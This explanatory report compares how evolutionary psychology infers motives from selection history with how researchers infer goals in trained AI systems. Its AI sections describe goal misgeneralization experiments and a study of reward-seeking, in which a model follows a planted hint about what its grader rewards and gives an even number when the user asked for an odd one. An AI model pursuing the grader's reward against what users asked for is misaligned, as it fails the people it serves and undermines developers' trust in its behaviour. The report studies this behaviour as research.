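# Evolutionary psychology's method of inferring motives, and what its record implies for inferring AI goals

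## What does it mean to infer a motive from a history of selection?

Evolutionary psychology explains how people think, feel and act in terms of the problems their ancestors had to solve. It took shape in the 1980s, when John Tooby, Leda Cosmides, David Buss and a few colleagues set out to combine the biology of natural selection with cognitive psychology, which describes the mind as processing information. Much of the field's work is inferring motives. A motive is an internal state that makes a person or system act to bring something about, and a motive aimed at an outcome, such as a full stomach or a faithful partner, is a goal. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so evolutionary psychologists ask what past conditions would have favoured and infer from that what people want now.

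AI researchers have begun to reason in a similar way. A developer trains an AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour, and wants to know what the system will pursue once the rewards stop. Like evolutionary psychologists, the developer infers a present motive from a history of selection, and both inferences can go wrong at the same step.

### Selection, adaptation and by-product

In natural selection, organisms pass their features to their offspring with occasional random changes. Most of these changes do harm because they disrupt a body that already works, so their carriers leave fewer offspring. A few changes help their carriers leave more offspring, who inherit the change, and over many generations the new version can replace the old one throughout the species.

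Tooby and Cosmides (2005), in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, illustrate this with incest. Children of close relatives suffer more often from genetic disease. If a mutation made people find family members sexually repugnant, those people would have healthier children, more of whom would live to reproduce. The aversion would spread even if nobody knew anything about genetics.

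A selection pressure is a feature of an environment that makes some traits spread at the expense of others. Here, it is the ill health of inbred children. Biologists measure a trait's success by fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring its bearers can expect, with some allowance for the offspring of relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The pressure also has to last, because Tooby and Cosmides estimate that selection takes thousands of generations to build a complex mental mechanism.

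Under the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, a trait is an adaptation for some task if the members of a population have it today because their ancestors underwent selection for it, and if it raised those ancestors' fitness by performing that task. A trait can therefore be useful for a task without being an adaptation for it. Sea turtles dig in the sand with their forelegs to bury their eggs, but that is not why they have forelegs. A trait can also remain an adaptation after it stops being useful, as with the shrunken eyes of animals that live in dark caves. *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (Sober and Wilson, 2011) distinguishes calling a trait an adaptation, which is a claim about its history, from calling it adaptive, which is a claim that it promotes survival or reproduction.

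Some traits are by-products, which spread only because they came with other traits that selection favoured. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, give skateboarding as an example. Walking on two legs requires a fine sense of balance, which also lets people ride skateboards, although no ancestor benefited from being able to do so.

When traits occur together, it can be hard to tell which one was selected for. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) discusses a toy that sorts marbles through a filter with round holes. Suppose that all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles fall through, but their colour does not cause them to. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* round ones, because "selection for" is a claim about causes. Someone who saw only the marbles at the bottom would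 have to look at the holes to tell which trait had mattered.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Even if we know exactly why a trait spread, we still don't know the motive. For most of human history, sugar and fat were scarce and worth some trouble to obtain. People who enjoyed sweet food went to that trouble, ate better and left more children, so a liking for sweetness spread. But a person who buys an ice cream wants the ice cream. They aren't trying to have more descendants, and they usually aren't seeking calories either. The liking also persists where it does harm. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment.

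Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers". Part of their evidence is that men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. People in wealthy countries also choose to have fewer children than they could afford. Both facts would be hard to explain if people's goal were to reproduce as much as possible.

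The sugar case also shows that the same history of selection can fit several motives. A liking for sweetness would have fed an ancestor well, but so would a liking for ripe fruit or a reasoned wish for calories. When sweet things were mostly fruit and fruit was mostly nourishing, all three would have led to nearly the same meals. An artificial sweetener separates them because it satisfies a liking for sweetness but not a wish for calories. The ancestral diet included few foods that could separate the motives in this way.

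Evolutionary psychologists narrow the possibilities by reverse engineering, or working out a mechanism's design from the tasks it had to perform. As Tooby and Cosmides describe it, a researcher specifies a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly, lists the properties a mental program would need to solve it well, and then tests whether people have a program with those properties.

### The six tenets

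The procedure rests on a particular picture of the mind. Tooby and Cosmides set it out in six tenets, which in plain words are these:

1. The brain is a computer that natural selection built. Its function is to take in information and use it to direct behaviour and regulate the body.
2. Behaviour comes from the brain's programs as they respond to information. To understand what someone did, one needs to know both what information the person had and how the programs work.
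3. The programs exist because they helped ancestors who lived by hunting and gathering to survive and reproduce, and did so better than the alternatives that arose.
4. Behaviour that was useful in that life need not be useful in this one.
5. The brain contains many different programs, and many or all of them specialise in one kind of problem.
6. A description of these programs helps to explain culture and society, because they affect which ideas people find appealing and pass on.

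The ancestral environment, which the literature calls the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA), is the set of past conditions that selected for a given adaptation. It differs from one adaptation to another and is not a single place or period. Tooby and Cosmides contrast the eye with fatherly care. Daylight, part of the eye's ancestral environment, has stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, while the conditions that led human males to provide for their young are almost certainly less than two million years old.

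Many scientists apply evolution to human behaviour without accepting this list. Human behavioural ecologists explain what people do in evolutionary terms without appealing to psychological mechanisms, and they reject the idea that one period of the past produced all the important adaptations. Developmental psychobiologists emphasise how behaviour develops during an individual's life, and think that much of it needs no special adaptation. The philosopher David Buller capitalises "Evolutionary Psychology" to distinguish the tradition of Tooby and Cosmides from the rest. This report uses the lower-case name for that tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of biology broadly agree, though not unanimously, that the tradition is deeply flawed, but these critics, including Buller, mostly welcome the use of evolutionary theory in psychology. The fifth tenet,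 on specialised programs or "modules", is among the most heavily criticised.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Developers usually build a language model in stages.

The first is pretraining, in which the developers have the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values to make the next predictions slightly better. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In fine-tuning, the developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant replies as they would like.

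The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer or a computer program, or works through a task of many steps. A grader scores the result, and the algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model, or a person. The developers then deploy the model, releasing it to users whose requests may be quite unlike anything in its training. The stages can overlap or repeat, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The data, tasks and rewards together make up the training environment.

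A system can consistently earn high reward without having the goal that the reward was meant to encourage, as a simple video game shows.

### The agent that ran right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent on a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded it only for reaching the coin. The levels varied a great deal, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

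The reward was correctly specified, but in every training level "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" called for the same behaviour and earned the same score, so the scores could not favour one over the other. In Sober's filter, inspecting the holes shows what the marbles were selected for. Langosco and colleagues also knew exactly what they were selecting for, because they had written the reward rule themselves, but this did not tell them what the agent would pursue. They suggest that agents tend to adopt whichever stand-in for the reward is easier to learn.

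A third possibility was that the agent was heading for the end wall. To check, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

It is less certain how completely the agent ignored the coin. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent picked up the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Because the coin often lies on the way to the right, this small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so their agent may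 have been weakly drawn to the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. But a few cases that separate the right goal from the wrong one may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that when such cases are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little reward on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It was trained on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although no shield had ever earned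 it a reward.

Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it, so this is a weaker notion than a motive as defined above. It is established that the agent runs right, but it is a further claim that some internal state is directed at the right-hand end, and the experiment with the passable wall supports that claim only in part.

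For language models, one possible stand-in is the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call it reward-seeking when a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. In one example, a checkpoint from late in training was asked for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. When the grader rewards what the user wants, it is hard to tell which of them a model is serving.

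### The comparison

Langosco and colleagues themselves liken their agents to people, who care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. Set side by side, with sugar and the coin as examples, the two cases look like this:

| Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Ancestral environment: sweet food is scarce and nourishing | Training environment: the coin is always at the right-hand end |
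| Fitness: surviving offspring | Reward: 10 for the coin |
| Adaptation: a liking for sweetness | Learned disposition: running right |
| Modern life: ice cream is cheap and plentiful | Deployment: the coin may be anywhere |

The table presents a comparison but does not show that its rows really match. That question is still open, and researchers disagree about whether training changes a network in anything like the way selection changes a species.

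## How do evolutionary psychologists predict a motive from an ancestral problem?

Evolutionary psychologists can reason backward about motives, starting with a trait that people plainly have and looking for a past use that would explain it. They can also reason forward, starting with a problem that ancestors faced and predicting a mechanism that nobody has yet observed, and only this method can identify a motive before it appears in behaviour.

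### From a problem to a prediction

Forward reasoning is reverse engineering done before anyone has observed the mechanism. Researchers name a problem that recurred over many generations, work out what information ancestors could have had and what a good solution would need to do with it, predict a mechanism with particular inputs and outputs, and then look for that mechanism in living people.

A venomous snake's bite could kill, and the only warning might be a rustle or a glimpse of something long in the grass. A good solution would be to spot that shape quickly and learn to fear it without needing many bites. Evolutionary psychologists therefore predict that people notice snakes sooner than harmless things and learn to fear them more easily. *Evolutionary Psychology: Controversies, Questions, Prospects, and Limitations* (Confer, Easton et al., 2010) reports that experiments support both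 predictions. Snakes and spiders in a cluttered picture attract attention far more than harmless objects do, and people learn to fear snakes faster than they learn to fear most other things. Snakes, spiders and heights also appear much more often on lists of common phobias than cars and guns, which are more dangerous today.

People already knew that humans fear snakes, but analyzing the task adds claims about how the fear works that experiments can check. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) compare the mind's programs to expert systems, an older kind of AI software that applies specialist rules to one subject. Each program has its own concepts, inference methods and decision rules, and particular cues activate it. On this view, predicting a motive means specifying which cues arouse it and what it makes people do.

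Finding the predicted behaviour does not by itself show that selection produced it. The anthropologist Edward Hagen, in an essay for ProSocial World, lists four kinds of evidence for a psychological adaptation:

1. The ancestral environment posed a particular problem, such as telling different foods apart.
2. Solving the problem would have given people with the trait higher fitness than people without it.
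3. People today can solve precisely this problem, and researchers can ideally describe how they do it.
4. The ability develops reliably in almost everyone, or almost everyone of one sex, in any environment not too unlike the ancestral one.

Vision easily passes all the tests, but reading fails the fourth because many populations do not read and many individuals never learn to. Hagen grants that if literacy had become universal, and everyone had forgotten that people once lived without it, reading would look like an adaptation too. The philosopher Subrena Smith uses reading to illustrate her matching problem, which requires researchers to show that a present mechanism descends from an ancestral one that did the same job.

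### Recognising a brother or sister

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) carried out all four steps in unusual detail in *The architecture of human kin detection*. They began with two selection pressures. First, inbreeding produced less healthy children. Second, because relatives share genes, ancestors who directed their help towards kin spread their own genes more effectively than those who helped everyone alike. Responding to either pressure requires information about how closely another person is related to oneself.

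People cannot see relatedness directly, and a child cannot learn from experience which cues indicate it, because checking a cue would require already knowing who is related to whom. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that selection must have built in the use of certain cues, and they looked for cues that would have been reliable among hunter-gatherers. The best was seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. A younger child could not have seen this for an older sibling, so the researchers proposed a weaker cue for that case, the number of years the two children lived together while their parents were raising them.

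They then proposed that the mind combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, which they call the kinship index, and that this index regulates both generosity and sexual aversion. If so, years of living together should affect people who never saw their mother with the newborn sibling, but have much less effect, or none, on people who did, because the better cue has already determined the estimate. The pattern should also be the same for generosity as for aversion to incest, though the two have little else in common.

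Researchers cannot ethically rearrange families for an experiment, so Lieberman and colleagues used existing differences between families. They surveyed more than 600 people, most of them around twenty years old. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling. Another group ranked 19 offences by how wrong they were, including incest between a brother and sister they did not know. The researchers counted the mother-and-newborn cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother.

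The table gives the correlation between years lived together and each measure. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Mother-and-newborn cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity to the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

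On every measure, living together made a difference only for people who lacked the better, mother-and-newborn cue. A statistical test of this interaction gave a clear result for three of the four measures, but not for moral opposition, for which the researchers had only 74 people. People without the mother-and-newborn cue had to live with a sibling for about 14 to 18 years before their responses matched those of people who had it.

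A stable or religious family might keep children at home longer and also teach them to condemn incest. If that explained the result, years spent living with a brother should predict a man's views on incest as well as years spent living with a sister. For siblings of the same sex, the correlation was about zero, although the sample was just 30.

People's beliefs about who was related to them mattered less than the cues. The longer people had lived with a sibling, the more generous they were and the more averse to sexual contact, even if they believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. Selection favoured helping relatives and not mating with them, but the motives it produced respond to shared childhoods and a mother's care, which used to go along with relatedness. These cues stand in for relatedness, much as the right-hand end of the level stands in for the coin in CoinRun, but here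 the researchers worked out from the task what the stand-ins should be.

Evolutionary psychologists built on Edward Westermarck's 1891 proposal that growing up together dulls sexual attraction. Later researchers had found that unrelated children raised together were less likely to marry each other, and that couples who had lived together as children had fewer children and divorced more often. The evolutionary psychologists added the mother-and-newborn cue, the link to generosity and the rule for combining the cues by reasoning forward from the ancestral problem.

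The evidence is also correlational, and Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that an unidentified cue closely related to their two cues might be responsible. Only older siblings can have the mother-and-newborn cue, so comparing people with and without it could reflect birth order. Among older siblings alone, the cue still predicted generosity after the researchers controlled for years together (a correlation of 0.22), while years together predicted almost nothing after they controlled for the cue (0.04). But only 16% of older siblings lacked the cue, so this comparison depends on few people.

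### When one mistake costs more than another

A cue can also be ambiguous, so that a person has to act without knowing whether it is genuine. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, distinguish two possible mistakes, a false alarm and a miss. Engineers make fire alarms oversensitive because a missed fire does far more harm than a needless alarm. If one kind of mistake harmed ancestors more than the other over many generations, selection should have biased human judgement towards the less harmful one, even if people then made more mistakes overall.

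Haselton and Buss make this argument in words, and a little algebra makes it exact. Suppose that a rustle in the leaves is a snake with probability p. Jumping away when there is no snake costs C_false, staying put when there is one costs C_miss, and correct choices cost nothing. Someone who jumps is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of jumping is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of staying put is p × C_miss. Jumping is therefore the cheaper choice when

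(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss). So it pays to jump whenever p is above the threshold

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless jump and a snakebite do equal harm, jumping is the better choice when the probability of a snake is above 1/2. If a needless jump does 1 unit of harm and a bite does 9, the threshold falls to 1/10. Suppose one rustle in five is a snake. Over ten rustles, a person who always jumps makes eight mistakes with a total harm of 8, while a person who never jumps makes two mistakes with a total harm of 18.

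Haselton and Buss applied the idea to courtship. An ancestral man who wrongly thought that a woman was interested in him lost some time and effort, while one who failed to notice real interest lost a chance to have a child. Haselton and Buss therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest. For women, the more harmful mistake was to trust the commitment of a man who then left them to raise a child alone, so they predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment. They also predicted that men would not overestimate the sexual interest of their own sisters.

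Psychologists already knew that men seem to overestimate women's interest. In 1982 Antonia Abbey had pairs of strangers talk while a hidden man and woman watched, and the men saw more sexual interest in the women than the women did. The prediction that women would be sceptical of men's commitment was new. Haselton and Buss surveyed 217 students and found that women rated men's inclination to avoid commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. The sexes did not differ significantly in how they rated women.

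In a second study, 289 students rated sexual interest on a scale from −3 to +3. Men rated women's interest at 0.12 on average, while women rated other women's at −0.34 and their own at −1.69. Haselton and Buss took the true level to lie between the women's two figures, because women may understate their own interest and overstate that of other women. By that measure, the men's estimate was too high. As predicted, men rated their sisters far lower than other women, at −1.03. But women also rated their brothers much lower than other men, at −0.50 against 1.37. This drop was larger than the men's, and Haselton and Buss had not predicted it. Perhaps people of both sexes dislike thinking about their siblings in sexual terms.

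The derivation also has a gap, because the formula determines when a man should approach a woman but not what he should believe about her. A man who correctly judged the odds to be one in five could approach anyway. He would behave just like a man who overestimated the odds, and selection acts on what people do. The ancestral problem therefore fits more than one state of mind, as it did with a liking for sweetness and a wish for calories.

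Later researchers have confirmed the pattern more often than the explanation. For *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* (2020), Lee, Sidari and colleagues arranged 3,850 three-minute meetings among 1,226 students. After each meeting, both students rated their own interest and guessed the other's. For the same level of stated interest, men's guesses were 0.44 points higher than women's on a seven-point scale. But both men and women guessed higher if they were interested themselves, considered themselves attractive, or were open to casual sex. After the researchers allowed for these three factors, the difference between the sexes fell to 0.03 points.

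A person's own interest had the largest effect. Men may overestimate women's interest simply because they are interested more often and assume that the feeling is mutual. Haselton and Buss had objected that supporters of a similar idea devised it after the fact and had not tested it independently, but it has now done well in a large test. Selection could still have favoured this kind of projection for the reasons Haselton and Buss give, but explaining men's overestimates would not require a mechanism specific to men.

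Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, describes a study that found no overestimation by men and suggested that flawed methods had produced the earlier findings. Obrecht and Agrillo (2026), in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, review 83 studies and report many replications, some of them outside the West. They cite evidence that men in long-term relationships underestimate their partners' interest. Participants' average age across the studies was 22.9, and Obrecht and Agrillo know of no attempt to repeat the finding in people over 40.

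Error management theory gives no firm prediction for that age group. Obrecht and Agrillo point out that the bias might fade as men's fertility declines, or might persist because a false alarm still does little harm. The formula gives a definite answer only if one knows how much harm each error did, and nobody can now measure how much a futile approach or a missed opportunity harmed an ancestor. At least one further result supports the account of women's scepticism about commitment. Obrecht and Agrillo cite a study that found this scepticism in young women but not in women past menopause, which makes sense if it evolved to prevent pregnancies by men who would leave.

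### Why a prediction counts for more than an explanation

One proposal from 2007 is that contagious yawning evolved because it kept groups vigilant. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives this as an example of backward reasoning. Darwin had described contagious yawning in baboons in 1872, so the proposal predicted nothing new, and the article describes it as practically impossible to test.

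An explanation devised after the fact may be true, but its fit with the facts is weak evidence for it, because the theorist chose it to fit. If yawns were not contagious, a theorist could have explained that too, perhaps by arguing that a group is safer when one member's tiredness does not spread to the rest. A prediction made beforehand cannot be adjusted to suit the result. If it comes true, either the reasoning was sound or the theorist was lucky, and luck is less plausible the more surprising the prediction was. The psychologist Lisa DeBruine, quoted in Scientific American, therefore says the real power of an evolutionary perspective lies in "generating novel predictions", not in explaining familiar behaviour.

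A prediction is better evidence for a theory if it was made before the data were collected and if few other theories would have led to it. Almost any theory would predict that men and women differ somehow in courtship. Few other theories would predict that years of living with a sibling matter only to people who missed the sibling's infancy. Evolutionary psychologists also have a lifetime's experience of human motives, so they can seldom predict a motive from an ancestral problem alone. For example, a researcher who derives a fear of snakes from the dangers of the savannah already knew that people fear snakes.

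### Hits and misses

Defenders of the field have published lists of predictions that came true. Confer and colleagues describe research by James Nairne and others, who reasoned that memory should be especially good for matters of survival. Participants rated words for relevance to a survival scenario, then took a surprise memory test. They remembered more of the words than people who had rated them for other purposes or used well-known memory aids such as forming a mental picture.

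Two other predictions on the list come from error management theory. Falls are dangerous, so people should overestimate heights when looking down, and one study found that they judged a drop to be 32% greater from the top than from the bottom. Approaching animals are more dangerous than retreating ones, so people should hear approaching sounds, more than receding ones, as closer than they are, and they do.

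The psychologist Laith Al-Shawaf makes a similar case in an essay quoted in *Evolutionary psychology for the tyro* (Why Evolution Is True, 2023). He emphasises that researchers made the predictions he describes, including some about disgust and anger, before they ran the studies. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of sexual jealousy and sex differences in mate preferences, though critics dispute the evolutionary explanation of both. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who called work in the field "fairy tales" in a 2000 review, concluded in *Is evolutionary psychology worthless?* (2012) that the field contained some valuable work among the bad.

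These lists do not provide a success rate, because their authors picked the entries and a prediction that fails in a small study may never be published. The same authors also list failures. Confer and colleagues, who include Buss, name one hypothesis that has not held up, that men evolved a preference for virgins as long-term partners. A rationale for it is easy to supply, since a man who married a virgin could be surer that her first child was his.

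Another failure concerns male homosexuality. In the 1970s the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that genes for it might persist because gay men help their relatives to raise more children. A man shares half his genes with a child and a quarter with a niece or nephew, so his help would have to lead to two extra nieces or nephews for every child he does not have. In studies in several industrialised countries, gay men did not report investing more in their relatives' children than straight men did, and in one study they gave their siblings less money. Confer and colleagues consider the hypothesis refuted. So do Costello and colleagues, but they note some contrary evidence from Samoa and southern Mexico, where males attracted to men, many of whom live in a recognised third gender role, show somewhat more interest in helping their nieces and nephews.

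In 1993 Devendra Singh proposed that men have an evolved mechanism for detecting the ratio of a woman's waist to her hips, and that they prefer a ratio close to 0.7 because this preference helped their ancestors choose fertile mates. Singh tested this by asking men to rank drawings of women with different ratios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singh and others claimed consistent results across a wide variety of populations, but studies in 1998 and 2003 produced conflicting ones. The philosopher Stephen Downes writes in a handbook chapter on evolutionary psychology that the hypothesis was for some time a textbook case but has since come under severe criticism.

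If men in some populations prefer a different ratio, a fixed preference for 0.7 fails Hagen's fourth requirement, that the trait develop reliably in almost everyone. A looser hypothesis, such as that men learn what healthy women look like where they live, could survive but would predict much less.

The ovulatory shift hypothesis failed even though it was a proper forward prediction. It held that women seek a reliable partner in general but are more attracted around ovulation to men who show signs of good genes, such as masculine or symmetrical faces. Few people would have guessed this from everyday experience, and early studies confirmed it. But Costello and colleagues report that in 2014 one meta-analysis, covering 134 effects from 50 studies, found small shifts in what women wanted from short-term partners, while another, covering 58 studies, found no significant shift.

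Larger and more careful studies mostly did not find the predicted shift. One followed 584 women and found no link between their hormones and a preference for masculine faces. Another, which confirmed ovulation in 157 women with urine tests, found that women were more attracted to men during their fertile phase, but the increase was no larger for masculine men. Costello and colleagues still call the hypothesis cogent and logically consistent. In 2023, some of the researchers who first proposed it wrote that preference shifts appear to be weak overall and that the claims based on early studies "were likely too bold".

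## Can explanations of this kind be tested?

The ovulatory shift hypothesis combined a claim about the present, that women's preferences change around ovulation, with a claim about the past, that selection favoured the change. Researchers could test the first claim by studying living women, and it mostly failed. The second claim would have needed separate support even if the first had held up. Every evolutionary explanation of a motive contains two such claims, and critics who call these explanations untestable mostly mean the claim about the past.

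### Stories that are too easy to tell

The best-known objection comes from *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The paper begins with St Mark's in Venice, a church whose dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of the arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. These spaces are an unavoidable by-product of putting a dome on rounded arches, and the artists found a use for them. Each holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water in the narrow part below. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

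Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing animals into traits and inventing a use for each one. The human chin, for example, may not be a separate trait, since it is only the place where two growth areas in the jaw meet. The tiny forelegs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. When a proposed use turned out to be wrong, biologists tended to look for another use instead of another kind of explanation. Critics call explanations invented this way just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales.

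One of Gould and Lewontin's examples concerns sexual jealousy in birds. In a 1976 study, David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their own mates. Later they attacked the dummy less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a rival is a threat only until the eggs contain the male's own young. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the dummy. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. They suggested that an eastern male would risk too much by attacking his mate, because replacement females are scarce, and said that both results fitted evolutionary theory.

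Barash's explanation was still testable. Gould and Lewontin themselves suggest the test of showing a male the dummy for the first time after his mate has laid her eggs. They write that they would object much less if biologists gave up adaptive explanations that failed explicit tests. Evolutionary psychologists have sometimes given up such explanations, including the idea that gay men make up for having fewer children by helping their relatives.

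Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, describe evolutionary psychology as a framework that produces theories and that no single study could refute. But a study can refute a particular hypothesis, and two hypotheses from the same framework can compete. Nettle and Scott-Phillips add that evolutionary psychologists recognise by-products and constraints as alternative explanations. Gould and Lewontin had heard that defence from biologists, and answered that people who admit such alternatives in principle seldom consider them in practice. Judging by the subtitle of his 1995 parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, the biologist David Queller thought Gould and Lewontin's paper owed much to rhetoric.

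The familiar explanation of obesity is plausible but fits the evidence poorly. It holds that people overeat because sweet and fatty foods were once so scarce that selection never gave humans a way to limit their appetite for them. Nettle and Scott-Phillips reply that psychologists have known for decades about mechanisms that regulate sugar consumption. In Western countries, obesity also mainly affects poor people, especially poor women, rather than those who can afford to eat whatever they like. They favour an account in which appetite responds to how plentiful and predictable a person's food supply is. This replaces one adaptive story with another, a practice Gould and Lewontin criticised. But unlike the old account, the new one implies that people with an insecure food supply should tend to gain more weight, which researchers can check.

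### Widespread does not mean selected

Evolutionary psychologists often test a proposed adaptation by looking for it in many cultures because, as the philosopher Buller explains, they expect selection to make complex adaptations universal in a species. Buller and another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, object that such a survey can show that a preference is widespread but not that it is an adaptation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buller also thinks that evolutionary psychologists neglect rival explanations. For instance, some of the data they attribute to a preference for high-status partners might instead reflect people's tendency to pair with others of similar status.

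The objection is logically sound. Even if all complex adaptations were universal, some universal traits could have other causes. Literate people around the world develop a brain region that specialises in written words, yet writing is less than 6,000 years old, too recent for selection to have produced that region. A trait can also be an adaptation without being universal. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, points out that biologists count the number of eggs a bird lays and the way an animal forages as possible adaptations, and that these can vary within a species.

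A trait's universality makes one kind of test harder. Downes quotes a textbook method for identifying adaptations, which is to work out what a trait is for and then show that individuals with it pass on more genes than individuals without it. That comparison can't be made if everyone has the trait.

In *The Scientific Revolution of Evolutionary Psychology*, Costello and Thomas (2024) argue that evolutionary psychology finds larger, more universal and more replicable effects than its rivals do. Size, universality and replicability are good reasons to believe that an effect exists, but much weaker reasons to believe that selection produced it. Costello and Thomas also acknowledge that 81% of the samples in two of the field's journals in 2015 and 2016 were Western.

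Reviewers disagreed about the criticisms of evolutionary psychology in Buller's book *Adapting Minds* (2005). Downes, in the review symposium *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*, called them "carefully argued and devastating". The philosopher Edouard Machery and the anthropologist Clark Barrett concluded in *Debunking Adapting Minds* that the criticisms fail. They argued that Buller's target is not a separate school, because evolutionary psychologists of all kinds share conferences, journals and many theoretical commitments. They also rejected Buller's view that past environments changed too much to produce the adaptations that evolutionary psychologists propose. If he were right, they said, predators and prey could not have evolved in response to each other.

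Downes finds the first reply too quick, since researchers can publish in the same journals and still disagree about what an adaptation is. As for the second, Buller accepts that changing environments produce adaptations and doubts only that these would be specialised, organ-like mechanisms. Neither reply answers the complaint about cross-cultural surveys, which applies whether or not the school is distinct.

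### The matching problem

Smith's objection goes further, because it would apply even if researchers took every rival explanation seriously. Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that an evolutionary explanation of a present mechanism succeeds only if researchers can show three things:

1. The mechanism's function is one that selection favoured an ancestral mechanism for performing.
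2. The mechanism has this function because it descends from the ancestral one.
3. Researchers can identify which ancestral mechanism corresponds to which present one.

The second condition matters because a modern mind could resemble an ancient one without inheriting the resemblance. Similar experiences can produce similar brains in each generation, much as schooling produces the brain region used for reading in each new group of pupils.

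Some traits meet all three conditions. *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung 2024) gives the vertebrate heart as an example. Fossils show that ancient vertebrates had hearts like modern ones, many groups of living vertebrates have inherited hearts that contract, and in models, certain kinds of contraction pump blood more efficiently. But thoughts leave no fossils, and Smith considers other species too distant from humans to be a reliable guide. AI developers are better placed because they can save earlier versions of a model as checkpoints.

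Evolutionary psychologists try to make up for the lack of evidence by inferring our ancestors' mental mechanisms from the problems they faced. For example, they reason that because predators killed people, selection must have produced a mechanism for escaping predators. Smith replies that this works only if every mental structure is an adaptation, which nobody has reason to assume. Maung adds that researchers who substitute what they know of modern minds for the missing evidence commit what the philosopher Jan Sleutels calls "the Flintstones fallacy". They assume that ancient people thought as we do, and then use those supposed thoughts to explain ours.

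Smith also argues that researchers cannot tell when a modern behaviour and an ancient one are of the same kind. We usually classify behaviour by intention, so we count running for a bus and running away as different behaviours. Evolutionary psychologists cannot rely on intentions, because they explain behaviour by the computations that underlie them. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), Smith considers what they could use instead.

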